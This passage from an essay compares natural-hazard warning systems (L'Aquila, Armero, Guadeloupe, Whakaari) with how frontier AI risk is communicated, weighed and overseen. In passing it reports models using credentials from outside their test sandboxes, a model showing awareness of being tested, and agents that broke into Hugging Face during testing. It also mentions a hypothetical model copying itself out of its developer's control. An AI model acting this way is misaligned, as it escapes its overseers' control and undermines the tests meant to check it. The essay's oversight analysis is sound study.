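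A warning should give both the relative increase in risk and the absolute chance of disaster, which takes only one more sentence than giving either alone. If an agency announces only that the risk has risen a hundredfold, more people will act the first time, but they will feel cheated when they learn that the chance was still less than 1%. If it gives only the absolute figure, people may ignore the warning.

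People also need a precaution that is easy enough to be worth taking when the probability is low. In August 2024 they were told to prepare and to live normally, and many went shopping. In December 2025 they could take a simpler step and put their shoes by the bed.

Finally, somebody has to monitor how the media report the message. The L'Aquila scientists may not have known that journalists would attribute De Bernardinis's interview to them, but they had almost a week to correct it. David Ropeik, a columnist for Scientific American, blames them for leaving town without speaking to the public. That is slightly unfair to Barberi, who attended a press conference after the meeting, though the press conference received far less coverage than the interview's remark about a glass of wine.

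### How the public hears about AI risk

People learn about the risks of a frontier AI model mostly from the company that sells it. Developers publish long reports on what their models can do and how they behaved in tests. Specialists learn a lot from these reports, but they usually come out with a new model, so the public hears about the risk on the same day as the product and has no regular bulletin to compare the report with.

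The summary rating in such a report is often a single word. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). AI companies have not agreed on whether "low" means 1 in 20 or 1 in a million, or whether it covers the next month or the model's lifetime. Most people would call a 1% chance of disaster low, but in Japan it is enough for the government to ask people in 182 municipalities to sleep in their clothes.

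Anthropic did publish numbers behind the rating. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the 3.1% for the chance of a disaster. Anthropic also warned that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. This kind of caveat was missing in L'Aquila, and journalists leave it out when they have room for only one word.

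A company could instead state the event, the period and a range of probabilities, for example "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200 that this model causes a billion dollars of damage in the next year". Nobody can calculate this range the way seismologists calculate aftershock probabilities, so the company would have to label it as a judgement. It would still be more useful than "low", because outside experts could say if they thought it was too high, and readers could see if it rose the following year.

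Executives' statements can make a lab's assessments harder to follow. In October 2026 Google reported that using AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements may both be right, since AI can do much of the work without making research faster overall, and a lot can change in a month. But someone who read both the report and the interview would not know whether Google's assessment had changed, and far more people see interviews than read safety reports.

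The public also hears much more alarming estimates. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Christiano's "high" and Anthropic's "low" are compatible, because his estimate covers the whole industry over three years and Anthropic's covers one model. Most listeners won't make that distinction, and without a number they can't tell how far apart the two estimates are. Christiano is a leading expert and Giuliani was an amateur, but in both cases people had to choose between an individual's frightening warning and an institution's reassurance.

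Most AI warnings also contain no advice that ordinary people can act on. A hospital manager who reads that a model has reached Critical for cyberattacks doesn't learn what to change. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a more useful warning in November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). It reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents since September, but added that the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The hospital manager can respond to that by installing overdue updates and testing the backups.

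### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Someone who publishes a way to break a widely used code may cause the harm they are warning about, whereas publishing a map of a fault doesn't make the fault more likely to slip.

Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in December 2026. Their AI systems had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates, and the companies had told the US government. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On December 5 the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted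 access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

Outsiders cannot check the reassurance of "no immediate threat" without seeing the weaknesses. It may well be accurate, since a code that can be broken in theory may still be hard to break in practice, and both companies have strong reasons not to say something that other researchers could soon prove false. But the rule against reassuring people beyond what the evidence supports is hard to apply when publishing the evidence could be dangerous. The companies could let independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and say publicly whether they agree with the reassurance.

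Full publication is sometimes safe. In July 2026 Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so criminals had nothing to attack. Replacing a cryptographic scheme that already runs in millions of devices could take years, and attackers could use the published details throughout that time.

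The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy only delays their spread. If open-weight models trail closed ones in cryptography by six to seven months, as they do in cybersecurity, the companies may have about that long before many other people can find the same weaknesses. The delay helps only if the people who maintain the affected software know enough to start replacing it.

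A partial warning could help the companies. They could name the code that people should stop using and its replacement, but withhold the method of attack. Attackers would still learn where to look, and knowing that a weakness exists makes it much easier to justify months of searching. Publishing therefore makes most sense when defenders can replace the code faster than attackers can rediscover the method.

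The same problem arises with tests of what a model can do. If evaluators find that a closed model gives useful help with a biological weapon, they can tell the company privately and wait for it to add safeguards before publishing. If they find that an open-weight model gives such help after thousands of people have downloaded it, nobody can add safeguards to those copies, and an attacker can learn from the warning which model to use.

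## When a warning justifies costly action

The second half of premise 4 is that people who understand a warning act in proportion to the danger. It is hard to know what response is proportionate, because most warnings of rare disasters are not followed by a disaster. In 1985, Colombian officials had a hazard map and a year of volcanic unrest as warning, but they did not evacuate the town of Armero before a mudflow destroyed it. In 1976, officials on Guadeloupe evacuated a whole district for months, and the eruption they feared never came. A simple rule from economics helps judge both decisions without relying on hindsight.

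### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an official can pay C for protection that would avoid a loss of L if a disaster happened, and the chance of the disaster is P. Going without protection costs P × L on average, so protection is worth buying when

P > C / L

L includes only the loss that the action would avoid, so each action has its own threshold. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has a 1% chance of a damaging earthquake in the coming week. The earthquake would kill 100 people, and the government is willing to spend $1 million to save a life.

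| Action for one week | Cost | Deaths avoided if the earthquake comes | C / L | Worth it at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps shoes and a helmet by the bed | $10,000 | 6 | 0.17% | Yes |
| 400 people in the weakest buildings sleep elsewhere | $200,000 | 60 | 0.33% | Yes |
| The whole town leaves | $5 million | 100 | 5% | No |

Evacuating the town would save the most lives, but nearly all the money would be spent on moving people who would have survived at home. In *When are mitigation actions warranted*, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) similarly concluded from the L'Aquila case that evacuation is rarely cost-effective and that officials should concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

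Real inputs are much less precise than those in the table. Woo (2017), in *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, warns that estimates of P and of L / C could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Woo therefore uses the ratio of the expected saving, P × L, to the cost to judge how confident an official can be that acting is worthwhile. Confidence is only about 60% when the ratio is between one and two, and about 90% when it is above ten. In the invented town, the ratio is 6 for the shoes and 3 for moving people out of the weakest buildings, which correspond to 80% and 70% on Woo's scale.

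### Evacuating Vesuvius at 10%

The probability of a volcanic eruption can rise much higher than that of an earthquake, so evacuation is sometimes justified. In *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, Marzocchi and Woo (2009) worked out a threshold for evacuating the "red zone" around Mount Vesuvius, near Naples.

Marzocchi and Woo first needed a value for saving a life, so they used an existing relocation offer. Italian authorities had offered families €30,000, or about €8,600 a person, to move out of the red zone for good. A resident's chance of dying in an eruption over the following forty years was about 1%, so the offer implied a value of roughly €860,000 per life, which Marzocchi and Woo rounded down to €800,000.

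A three-month evacuation around Vesuvius would cost about €8,000 a person in lost income and output. If the volcano erupted, the evacuation would save the lives of about one evacuee in ten, at a cost of €80,000 per life saved. If a life is valued at €800,000, evacuating is worth the cost when the probability of an eruption is above 10%.

An official who ordered an evacuation every time there was a 10% chance of eruption would, on average, order nine needless evacuations for every necessary one. Marzocchi and Woo accept this, and say the public needs to learn that officials sound false alarms because they value people's lives highly. They also point out that a scientist who waits to be sure before speaking will speak much too late for the people living on the volcano.

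The threshold for evacuation is lower where more people would die without it. It drops to 1% in a small area that a hot flow of gas and ash would cover completely, because evacuation would save everyone there, and it rises farther from the volcano. Only about one in ten large Vesuvius eruptions would be big enough to threaten the outer "yellow zone", so even if an eruption were certain, the chance of danger there would be 10%. Evacuating that zone would make sense only if it saved more than a tenth of the people in it, which Marzocchi and Woo thought unlikely.

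They also consider whether officials should wait for the next bulletin. Waiting avoids a needless evacuation if the danger fades, but it leaves less time to get people out if the danger grows. If the danger is equally likely to fade or grow and C / L is 0.1, officials should evacuate at once when waiting would leave more than an extra 10% of residents stranded. Around Naples, where traffic could jam, waiting a day or two might strand that many.

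### When the loss is enormous

A larger potential loss justifies acting at a lower probability. Woo notes that some precautions at nuclear and chemical plants are justified even when the probability of an earthquake is low, because damage there could cause massive pollution. This is why such plants have stricter rules than warehouses.

When the loss has no obvious limit, the rule's result depends on the loss and probability that someone chooses. Suppose an action costs $10 billion. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the action is justified when the chance of disaster is above 1%. If someone values human extinction at $100,000 trillion, to include all the people who would never be born, the threshold falls to 1 in 10 million. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion for an event that has never happened, but under the rule the first justifies the action and the second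 does not.

Critics also object that the same arithmetic would justify spending $10 billion against any imaginable catastrophe, including one that the action itself might cause. A country that paused AI development to prevent a disaster might let a less careful developer take the lead. Applying the rule requires estimating how much an action changes the chance of disaster, and when that chance is tiny, it can be unclear whether the action raises or lowers it.

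The irreversibility of a loss is a better reason for caution than its size, as long as people will learn something by waiting. A company that delays a release by a month to finish its tests can still release the model afterwards, but it cannot take back published weights if the tests then go badly. This argument supports a delay with a set date and a planned test, but gives little support to a delay with neither.

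### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in the Colombian Andes. Earthquakes, steam and small explosions began there in November 1984. *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight, 1990) describes how institutions long did not believe the danger was real, until a steam explosion on September 11, 1985. Geologists published a preliminary hazard map in October and knew that melted ice could send mudflows down the valleys into several towns, including Armero.

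The volcano erupted on November 13, and mudflows killed about 23,000 people. Eos reports more than 25,000 deaths in Armero alone, out of about 30,000 residents. Officials had been due to examine and improve Armero's emergency plan on November 15.

Voight concludes that the government acted responsibly on the whole but was unwilling to accept the economic or political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. In this sense the catastrophe was "a calculated risk". Scientists had foreseen the hazard accurately but could not give a reliable last-minute warning. Fearnley, Winson and colleagues (2017), in *Volcano Crisis Communication*, put more weight on communication. They write that an alert went out in time but local authorities and residents did not act on it, probably because people in Armero had not understood the terms used in the education campaigns.

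The cost-loss rule suggests that the calculation was wrong. In Marzocchi and Woo's figures, moving someone for three months costs about 1% of the value of a life. Both amounts rise and fall with national income, so the ratio should be roughly right for Colombia too. If an evacuation would have saved 70% of the people in Armero, it was justified when the chance of a mudflow exceeded about 1.4% for a three-month evacuation, or about 6% for a full year. The chance was very probably higher than that by the autumn of 1985, when the volcano was already exploding and a map showed the town in the mudflow's path. A much cheaper option was to have residents rehearse a walk to higher ground and stay at home until the eruption began, since the mudflow took more than two hours to reach Armero.

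### Guadeloupe, 1976

Steam explosions began at La Soufrière, on Guadeloupe, on July 8, 1976, and about 25,000 people fled that day without being ordered to. Most had returned by late July. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a timeline of what followed. On August 10 a visiting volcanologist estimated a 25% chance that magma was involved and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, or 12.5% overall. Scientists then reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign of new magma near the surface. On August 15 the prefect, the French state's representative on the island, ordered about 73,600 people to evacuate. A day later he put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

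The glass turned out to be old material from an eruption in 1530. Officials reopened some areas from September but did not end the evacuation until December 15. The volcano had 26 explosions in all, none of them the large magmatic eruption that scientists had feared, and nobody died. Hincks and colleagues cite an estimated cost of about $342 million at the time, excluding uninsured belongings and livestock.

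To test whether the decision had been reasonable, Hincks and colleagues gathered seven volcanologists in 2007 and weighted their judgements by Cooke's method. The group used only observations available in 1976, although its members could not entirely forget what volcanologists had learned since. For August 31, the analysis estimated about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption or blast and about a 50% chance of no eruption.

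Under this rule, the evacuation was a close call on the August 10 estimate of 12.5% and clearly justified on the later estimate of 40%, even though the volcano never had a large eruption. If one evacuee in ten would have died in such an eruption, as at Vesuvius, then at 12.5% the evacuation would be expected to save about 910 lives. The cost per life saved would be roughly $375,000, or about $1.4 million in 2009 prices, which is slightly more than Marzocchi and Woo's minimum value for a life. At 40%, it would be expected to save about 2,900 lives at $117,000 each, which is well below their minimum.

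Few people on the island saw it that way. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) reports that some still consider the evacuation unnecessary. The evacuation reinforced a policy of moving the banana port away from Basse-Terre, the island's capital, and the town's economy suffered badly. Scientists' public quarrels also left a lasting distrust of science. The prefect's figure of 1 in 10,000 probably made matters worse. If he had told people that a large eruption was less likely than not, but that the danger was still far too high to stay, the quiet autumn would not have made him look wrong.

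### Whether false alarms stop people listening

Officials often fear that a false alarm will lead people to ignore the next warning. The evidence for this is mixed, and most of it comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) note in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that much of the research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had not found that false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. But when they interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning, they found that residents of counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have taken protective action. They also cite work by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in which a high rate of false alarms raised the likelihood of deaths and injuries by 29% to 40%.

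Unlike Trainor and colleagues, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. They used four surveys of about 4,100 people in the southeastern states. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because those who take warnings seriously also notice when nothing happens. In both studies, people's impressions of how often warnings were wrong had little to do with the real rate. That makes the effect that Trainor and colleagues found harder to explain, since residents can hardly have been reacting to a rate they did not know. Something else about those counties may have caused it.

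Laboratory results are also unclear. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite a winter weather experiment from the same research as showing that lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly change compliance. Both could be true if false alarms do some harm but a modest cut in their number is too small to notice.

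Lim and colleagues cite a study in which missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service. An agency that stays silent to protect its reputation may therefore damage it anyway. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public, which can reduce scepticism and increase trust.

Even a real cry-wolf effect might not change an official's decision much. Suppose a false alarm at Vesuvius reduced the share of people who left next time from 80% to 70%. An evacuation costing the same would save an eighth fewer lives, and the threshold for ordering it would rise from 10% to about 11.4%. But if nine false alarms in a row each cut the share by another eighth, the threshold would reach 33%. The decision therefore depends on whether the effect accumulates, and the tornado studies aren't enough to establish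 that for volcanoes. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, while people who have spent six months in an evacuation centre for nothing may be much slower to leave again.

### What evacuation would mean for AI

Nobody can move the public out of reach of an AI system, so the costly response has to fall on the system. A developer can restrict who uses a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or delay its release. It can also pause training. Here is an invented case in which a new model has a 1% chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster:

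| Action | Cost | Share of the harm prevented | Expected saving | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn software maintainers and add monitoring | $20 million | 10% | $100 million | Yes |
| Limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users | $200 million | 40% | $400 million | Yes |
| Delay release by three months | $1 billion | 50% | $500 million | No |
| Pause training for a year | $10 billion | 60% | $600 million | No |

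If the disaster would cost $5 trillion instead, all four actions satisfy the rule. The pause is still the wrong choice, because it costs $9 billion more than the delay and is expected to save only $5 billion more. Officials have to apply the rule to the extra cost and extra savings of each step, or a large enough loss will seem to justify all four actions.

Marzocchi and Woo's advice about waiting for the next bulletin also applies to model releases. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still restrict access if a test next month goes badly, so it loses less by waiting for better evidence. It no longer has that option once it publishes the weights. The threshold for delaying a release should therefore be much lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

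### Who pays for a false alarm

On Guadeloupe, the people harmed by the false alarm were mostly the people a real eruption would have killed. They had good reason to be angry about the harm, but also to want a warning. Officials and scientists risked their reputations either way.

In AI, a company that delays a model because of a false alarm bears much of the cost through lost sales, and customers go without the product. If the company releases the model and disaster follows, most of the victims will be other people. Suppose lawsuits and lost business would make the company bear 5% of the $100 billion loss. Limiting access would then save it an expected $20 million and cost it $200 million. Even warning software maintainers would save it an expected $5 million and cost it $20 million. A company that considered only its own finances would take none of the listed actions, although two of them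 are clearly worthwhile for society.

Competition makes this worse. The table assumes that no rival has a similar model. If a rival releases one without limits, attackers can use that instead, so the share of harm prevented might fall from 40% to 10%. The cautious company also loses customers, which might double its cost to $400 million. The expected saving would then be only $100 million, so limiting access would no longer be worthwhile even for society as a whole. If both companies limit access, attackers and customers can't switch to an unrestricted model, and most of the benefit returns. Volcanologists never face this problem, because evacuating one mountain does not make another more dangerous.

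A company's managers could also lose patience with false alarms before the public does. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) warns that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. After three delays with no confirmed danger, a manager with a competitor close behind will find it easy to argue against a fourth.

### If-then commitments and the coordination gap

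One way to resist that pressure is to decide in advance. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a stated action, such as withholding release until certain safeguards work, if a model reaches a stated capability. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does, and the promise requires little of the developer if the model never reaches the threshold. Marzocchi and Woo similarly want volcano officials to set their rules before a crisis, so that an inquiry can check whether the officials followed them.

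AI companies' frontier safety frameworks consist largely of such commitments, and governments have begun to require them. Zhang and colleagues report that California makes large developers publish a framework and follow it. The European Union's voluntary code of practice asks developers to define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached. It also asks them to estimate when their models might pass the highest tier, so that authorities have time to prepare.

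Mengesha objects that these policies focus on preventing harm and barely address how anyone would coordinate if prevention failed. A company's framework may state when it will stop a release, but a hospital, a cloud provider and a government agency would have to work out their responses during the crisis without knowing each other's plans. Some plausible events fit no company's categories, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives, since preparedness benefits everyone but only those who invest in it bear the cost. Uncertainty adds to the problem. In experimental games about climate change, players who did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they wanted to cooperate.

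Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the filings for gaps and conflicting plans. Companies might have to post bonds and lose them if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

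The Hugging Face breach supports this argument, since OpenAI's staff had an early alert but no rule for acting on it. A filed plan could have set that rule and listed whom each company should call. But a plan can go unused, as Armero's did. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that a full registry could give false confidence. Regular exercises, which would expose some of these plans, matter more than the filings.

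### A weekly council and a waiting period

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposed in August 2026 that the federal government convene a weekly AI risks council. According to her article in the Oman Observer, technical leaders from AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models. They would write a classified assessment for one senior White House official, who could order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly argues that the council would need no new agency or law, and says her old agency had already persuaded fierce competitors to share information about cyber threats.

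Giving the decision to one named official is the best part of the plan, because it makes it harder for everyone to wait for someone else. The council would mainly ask what the most dangerous plausible scenario is that fits the signals, and what to do now if it were true. That question is less satisfactory, because a good analyst can find an alarming scenario every week, and acting as though each were true would amount to treating them all as certain. Easterly does want the evidence for and against each scenario, and says that not every warning deserves drastic action. The council should also give each scenario a rough probability and list the cheap precautions first.

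Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed laws requiring frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His waiting period resembles closing a volcano's summit more than evacuating a city. Because it would bind every frontier developer, no company would lose customers to a domestic rival by obeying it.

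David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable, since a leading company can afford assessments and embedded evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, and Anthropic would strongly influence what counts as "much stronger". But the waiting period would burden the leading companies most, because they have the much stronger models. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers and having someone outside the industry write the definitions.

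The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. The best Chinese open-weight model trails the best closed models by about three months, so if American companies waited 90 days and Chinese developers kept up their pace, one waiting period could erase nearly the whole lead. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers make some of their progress by learning from American models and would have less to learn from during the wait.

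## Who monitors, who decides and who may publish

Premise 5 of the argument for an AI observatory is that an independent body with access does the monitoring. Geological surveys mostly have both independence and access, although their instruments are often sparse and their budgets insecure. Even a good survey can't protect people if nobody is responsible for acting on its warnings. In AI, the company that builds a model also runs most of the tests on it and owns the results, so outsiders usually need its permission to examine the model and sometimes to publish.

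### What makes a survey credible

The law that founded USGS in 1879 bars its director and staff from having any private interest in the land or minerals they survey, and from doing surveys for private companies. Congress had mining in mind, but the rule also suits volcano warnings, because a scientist who owned a hotel on a volcano would have a financial reason to delay a warning. Under a 1974 disaster relief law, USGS also has a duty to warn of eruptions, earthquakes and landslides. Scientists who only had permission to warn might decide it was safer to keep quiet, but the duty means they have to explain afterwards if they do.

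USGS and its partners own their instruments and put much of the data online almost immediately. A university seismologist who distrusts an alert level can download the same seismograms and check it. USGS gives up very little by sharing them, since seismograms contain no trade secrets.

Disagreements between scientists are harder to manage by law. After several crises in which volcanologists quarrelled with each other or with officials, an international committee wrote a code of conduct, *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises* (Newhall, Aramaki and colleagues, 1999). It starts from the principle that a volcanologist's highest duty in a crisis is to public safety. It asks scientists to share all data promptly, write down important statements before making them, and treat new forecasting methods as experimental until they prove reliable. It also asks agencies to choose team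 leaders for their leadership skills and to make sure that tired staff rest.

Newhall and colleagues' best-known advice is that a scientific team should speak publicly with a single voice, especially about forecasts and warnings. Officials who hear several voices may delay a decision or follow whichever scientist is most persuasive on television. Team members can still disagree. Each estimates the probability of each possible outcome, the team combines the estimates, and everyone who took part agrees to support the result. If serious differences remain, a neutral spokesperson explains them to the public. Newhall and colleagues add that people in some countries mistake an admission of uncertainty for incompetence, while people in others would suspect a cover-up if the scientists agreed perfectly.

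The code is voluntary, and scientists who sign up to it may still find it hard to follow. Ten years after helping to write it, Franco Barberi chaired the L'Aquila meeting, where the scientists' conclusions got less public attention than an official's television interview.

A single voice is also safe only if the data are public, so that outsiders can judge whether the agreed statement is fair. If they can't see the data, the most powerful person involved can decide the wording.

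### Sparse instruments and insecure budgets

In 2019 Congress directed USGS to build the National Volcano Early Warning System and authorised $55 million for it over five years. That is about $340,000 for each of the country's 161 potentially active volcanoes, to cover equipment, helicopter flights and repairs. The authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress still has to provide the money in each year's budget. Many volcanoes remain poorly monitored.

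Permit requirements can limit monitoring, as can a lack of money. Glacier Peak in Washington State, one of the most threatening volcanoes in the country, had a single seismometer for years, partly because it stands in a protected wilderness where new equipment needs a permit. A government agency with a legal duty to monitor a volcano may have to wait for another agency's permission to install instruments there.

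In 2025 the White House proposed cutting USGS's budget by more than a third for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress rejected most of the cut, but the proposal showed that a survey still depends on politicians even if it is independent of hotel owners. Temporary cuts can do permanent damage, because nobody can record missed readings later. A publicly funded AI monitor would have the same weakness, but funding from AI companies would be worse, because the monitor would depend on the companies it was monitoring.

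### The dispute over roles

In 2017 the Italian volcanologist Paolo Papale proposed a strict division of labour. Scientists should give officials probabilities based only on science, and officials should make the decisions. He also proposed abolishing alert levels, because a level such as Watch mixes a judgement about the volcano with a hint about what to do, which makes it hard to tell who was at fault when something goes wrong.

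Fearnley and Beaven (2018), in *Volcano alert level systems*, argue that scientists cannot keep their work separate from officials' decisions and shouldn't try. They draw on interviews and observation at the five US volcano observatories from 2007 to 2009. Earlier work by Fearnley had found that staff consult local people and consider social and political factors when they choose an alert level. Fearnley and Beaven also rely on a review of more than thirty cases from other fields, which found that officials use scientific information when it is credible, relevant to their needs, and produced in a way they consider legitimate. Publishing a number can establish only credibility. Relevance and legitimacy require two-way conversation, so Fearnley and Beaven recommend meetings and phone calls alongside the alert levels, and oppose standardising the levels further.

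The aviation colour code shows how users shape a scientific product. In 1990 the head of the Alaska observatory proposed four colours to a meeting of perhaps thirty scientists. Scientists from each speciality wanted their own hazard included, and the scheme grew into a table with six rows and six columns. After the meeting, the organisers went back to four colours because pilots needed something simple.

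Papale is right that officials need probabilities, because they cannot apply the cost-loss rule to the word "Watch". The history of alert levels also gives him some support. Alert levels began after Mount St. Helens, where the observatory had correctly warned of 19 of 21 explosions between 1980 and 1986, some three weeks ahead. Few volcanoes are that predictable, but a scale of rising levels may lead people to think the others are too.

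Scientists need to talk to officials before they can choose which probability to calculate. The chance of an eruption this year is little use to someone deciding whether to close a path this weekend. Scientists also need to know which paths and towns the decision covers, and how long it takes to clear them.

Dialogue may lead scientists and officials to count the same cost twice. Suppose scientists think there is a 12% chance of an eruption, enough to justify closing a resort, but choose a lower alert level because they know that closure would ruin the season. The mayor concludes from the low level that the danger is small, then weighs the ruined season against it again. It is probably best for scientists and officials to agree on the questions, and for scientists to answer them without considering who will lose money. The evidence from the US observatories doesn't settle the matter, because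 it comes from one country and describes how people worked without comparing the results of the two approaches.

### Whakaari, 2019

It was unclear who was responsible for the decision at Whakaari, also called White Island, although both sides of this dispute assume that someone is.

Whakaari is an active volcano about 48 kilometres off New Zealand's North Island. A family owned it, and a company they controlled licensed tour operators to take visitors into the crater. On 18 November 2019, GNS Science raised the alert level from 1 to 2, the highest level New Zealand uses for a volcano that isn't erupting. The tours continued. On 9 December the volcano erupted with 47 people on the island, and 22 of them died.

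The alert level, Level 2, accurately described heightened unrest and, like all New Zealand's levels, left safety advice to emergency managers. But the island belonged to no district, so a government minister in Wellington served as its local council. Tour operators decided each day whether to sail, and they earned nothing on days they stayed in port. Six days before the eruption, a GNS Science bulletin also said that the current activity posed no direct hazard to visitors. GNS Science was supposed to leave statements about safety to others, and this one was much easier to understand than "Level 2".

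The courts later had to answer the same question. New Zealand's workplace safety regulator charged thirteen organisations and people. A judge convicted the owners' company in 2023, but a higher court overturned the conviction in 2025, ruling that the company had only granted access to the island and did not manage or control the tours.

A probability might have helped, but only if someone had a rule for using it. Suppose there was a 10% chance of an eruption in the following four weeks, and that about 47% of the people in the crater would die, as happened on 9 December. Four weeks contain 672 hours, so the chance of death for someone who spends a given number of hours there is

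0.10 × (hours in the crater / 672) × 0.47

For a tourist on a one-hour visit, that is about 1 in 14,000. For a guide who spends 40 hours there over the four weeks, it is about 1 in 360. An official could reasonably allow the tourist's visit and forbid the guide's work. GNS Science used calculations like these to decide when its own staff could work on dangerous volcanoes, but nobody had set a limit for tourists or guides.

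Some places use the alert level to control access. Fearnley and Beaven explain that on Montserrat, the alert level for each zone determines who may enter it. If Whakaari had used such a rule, someone would have had to decide in advance whether tours could run at Level 2, and tour operators would have known the answer before selling tickets.

### METR inside Anthropic

Volcanologists can put a seismometer on a public hillside, but the most important AI models are on companies' own computers, often for months before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the London-based evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is still training the model or using it internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own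 testing. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which evaluators cannot examine by testing the model.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic also says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess, which resembles the 1879 rule for geologists.

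Anthropic compared the team to bank examiners who work inside a bank. But METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, while bank examiners have legal backing. A bank cannot send them home, and their regulators can order it to change what it is doing.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with its host in public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR acted as an independent monitor should, by judging the threshold separately from the level of danger and publishing an answer the company had not given. But METR could not make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic set the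 threshold and decides what follows from crossing it, so in Papale's terms it is both the scientist and the official.

Redactions have also become more important. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, redactions removed most of the key evidence. METR had kept the right to disclose this, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That right is valuable because it lets METR tell readers how much they are taking on trust.

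### Four assessors at OpenAI

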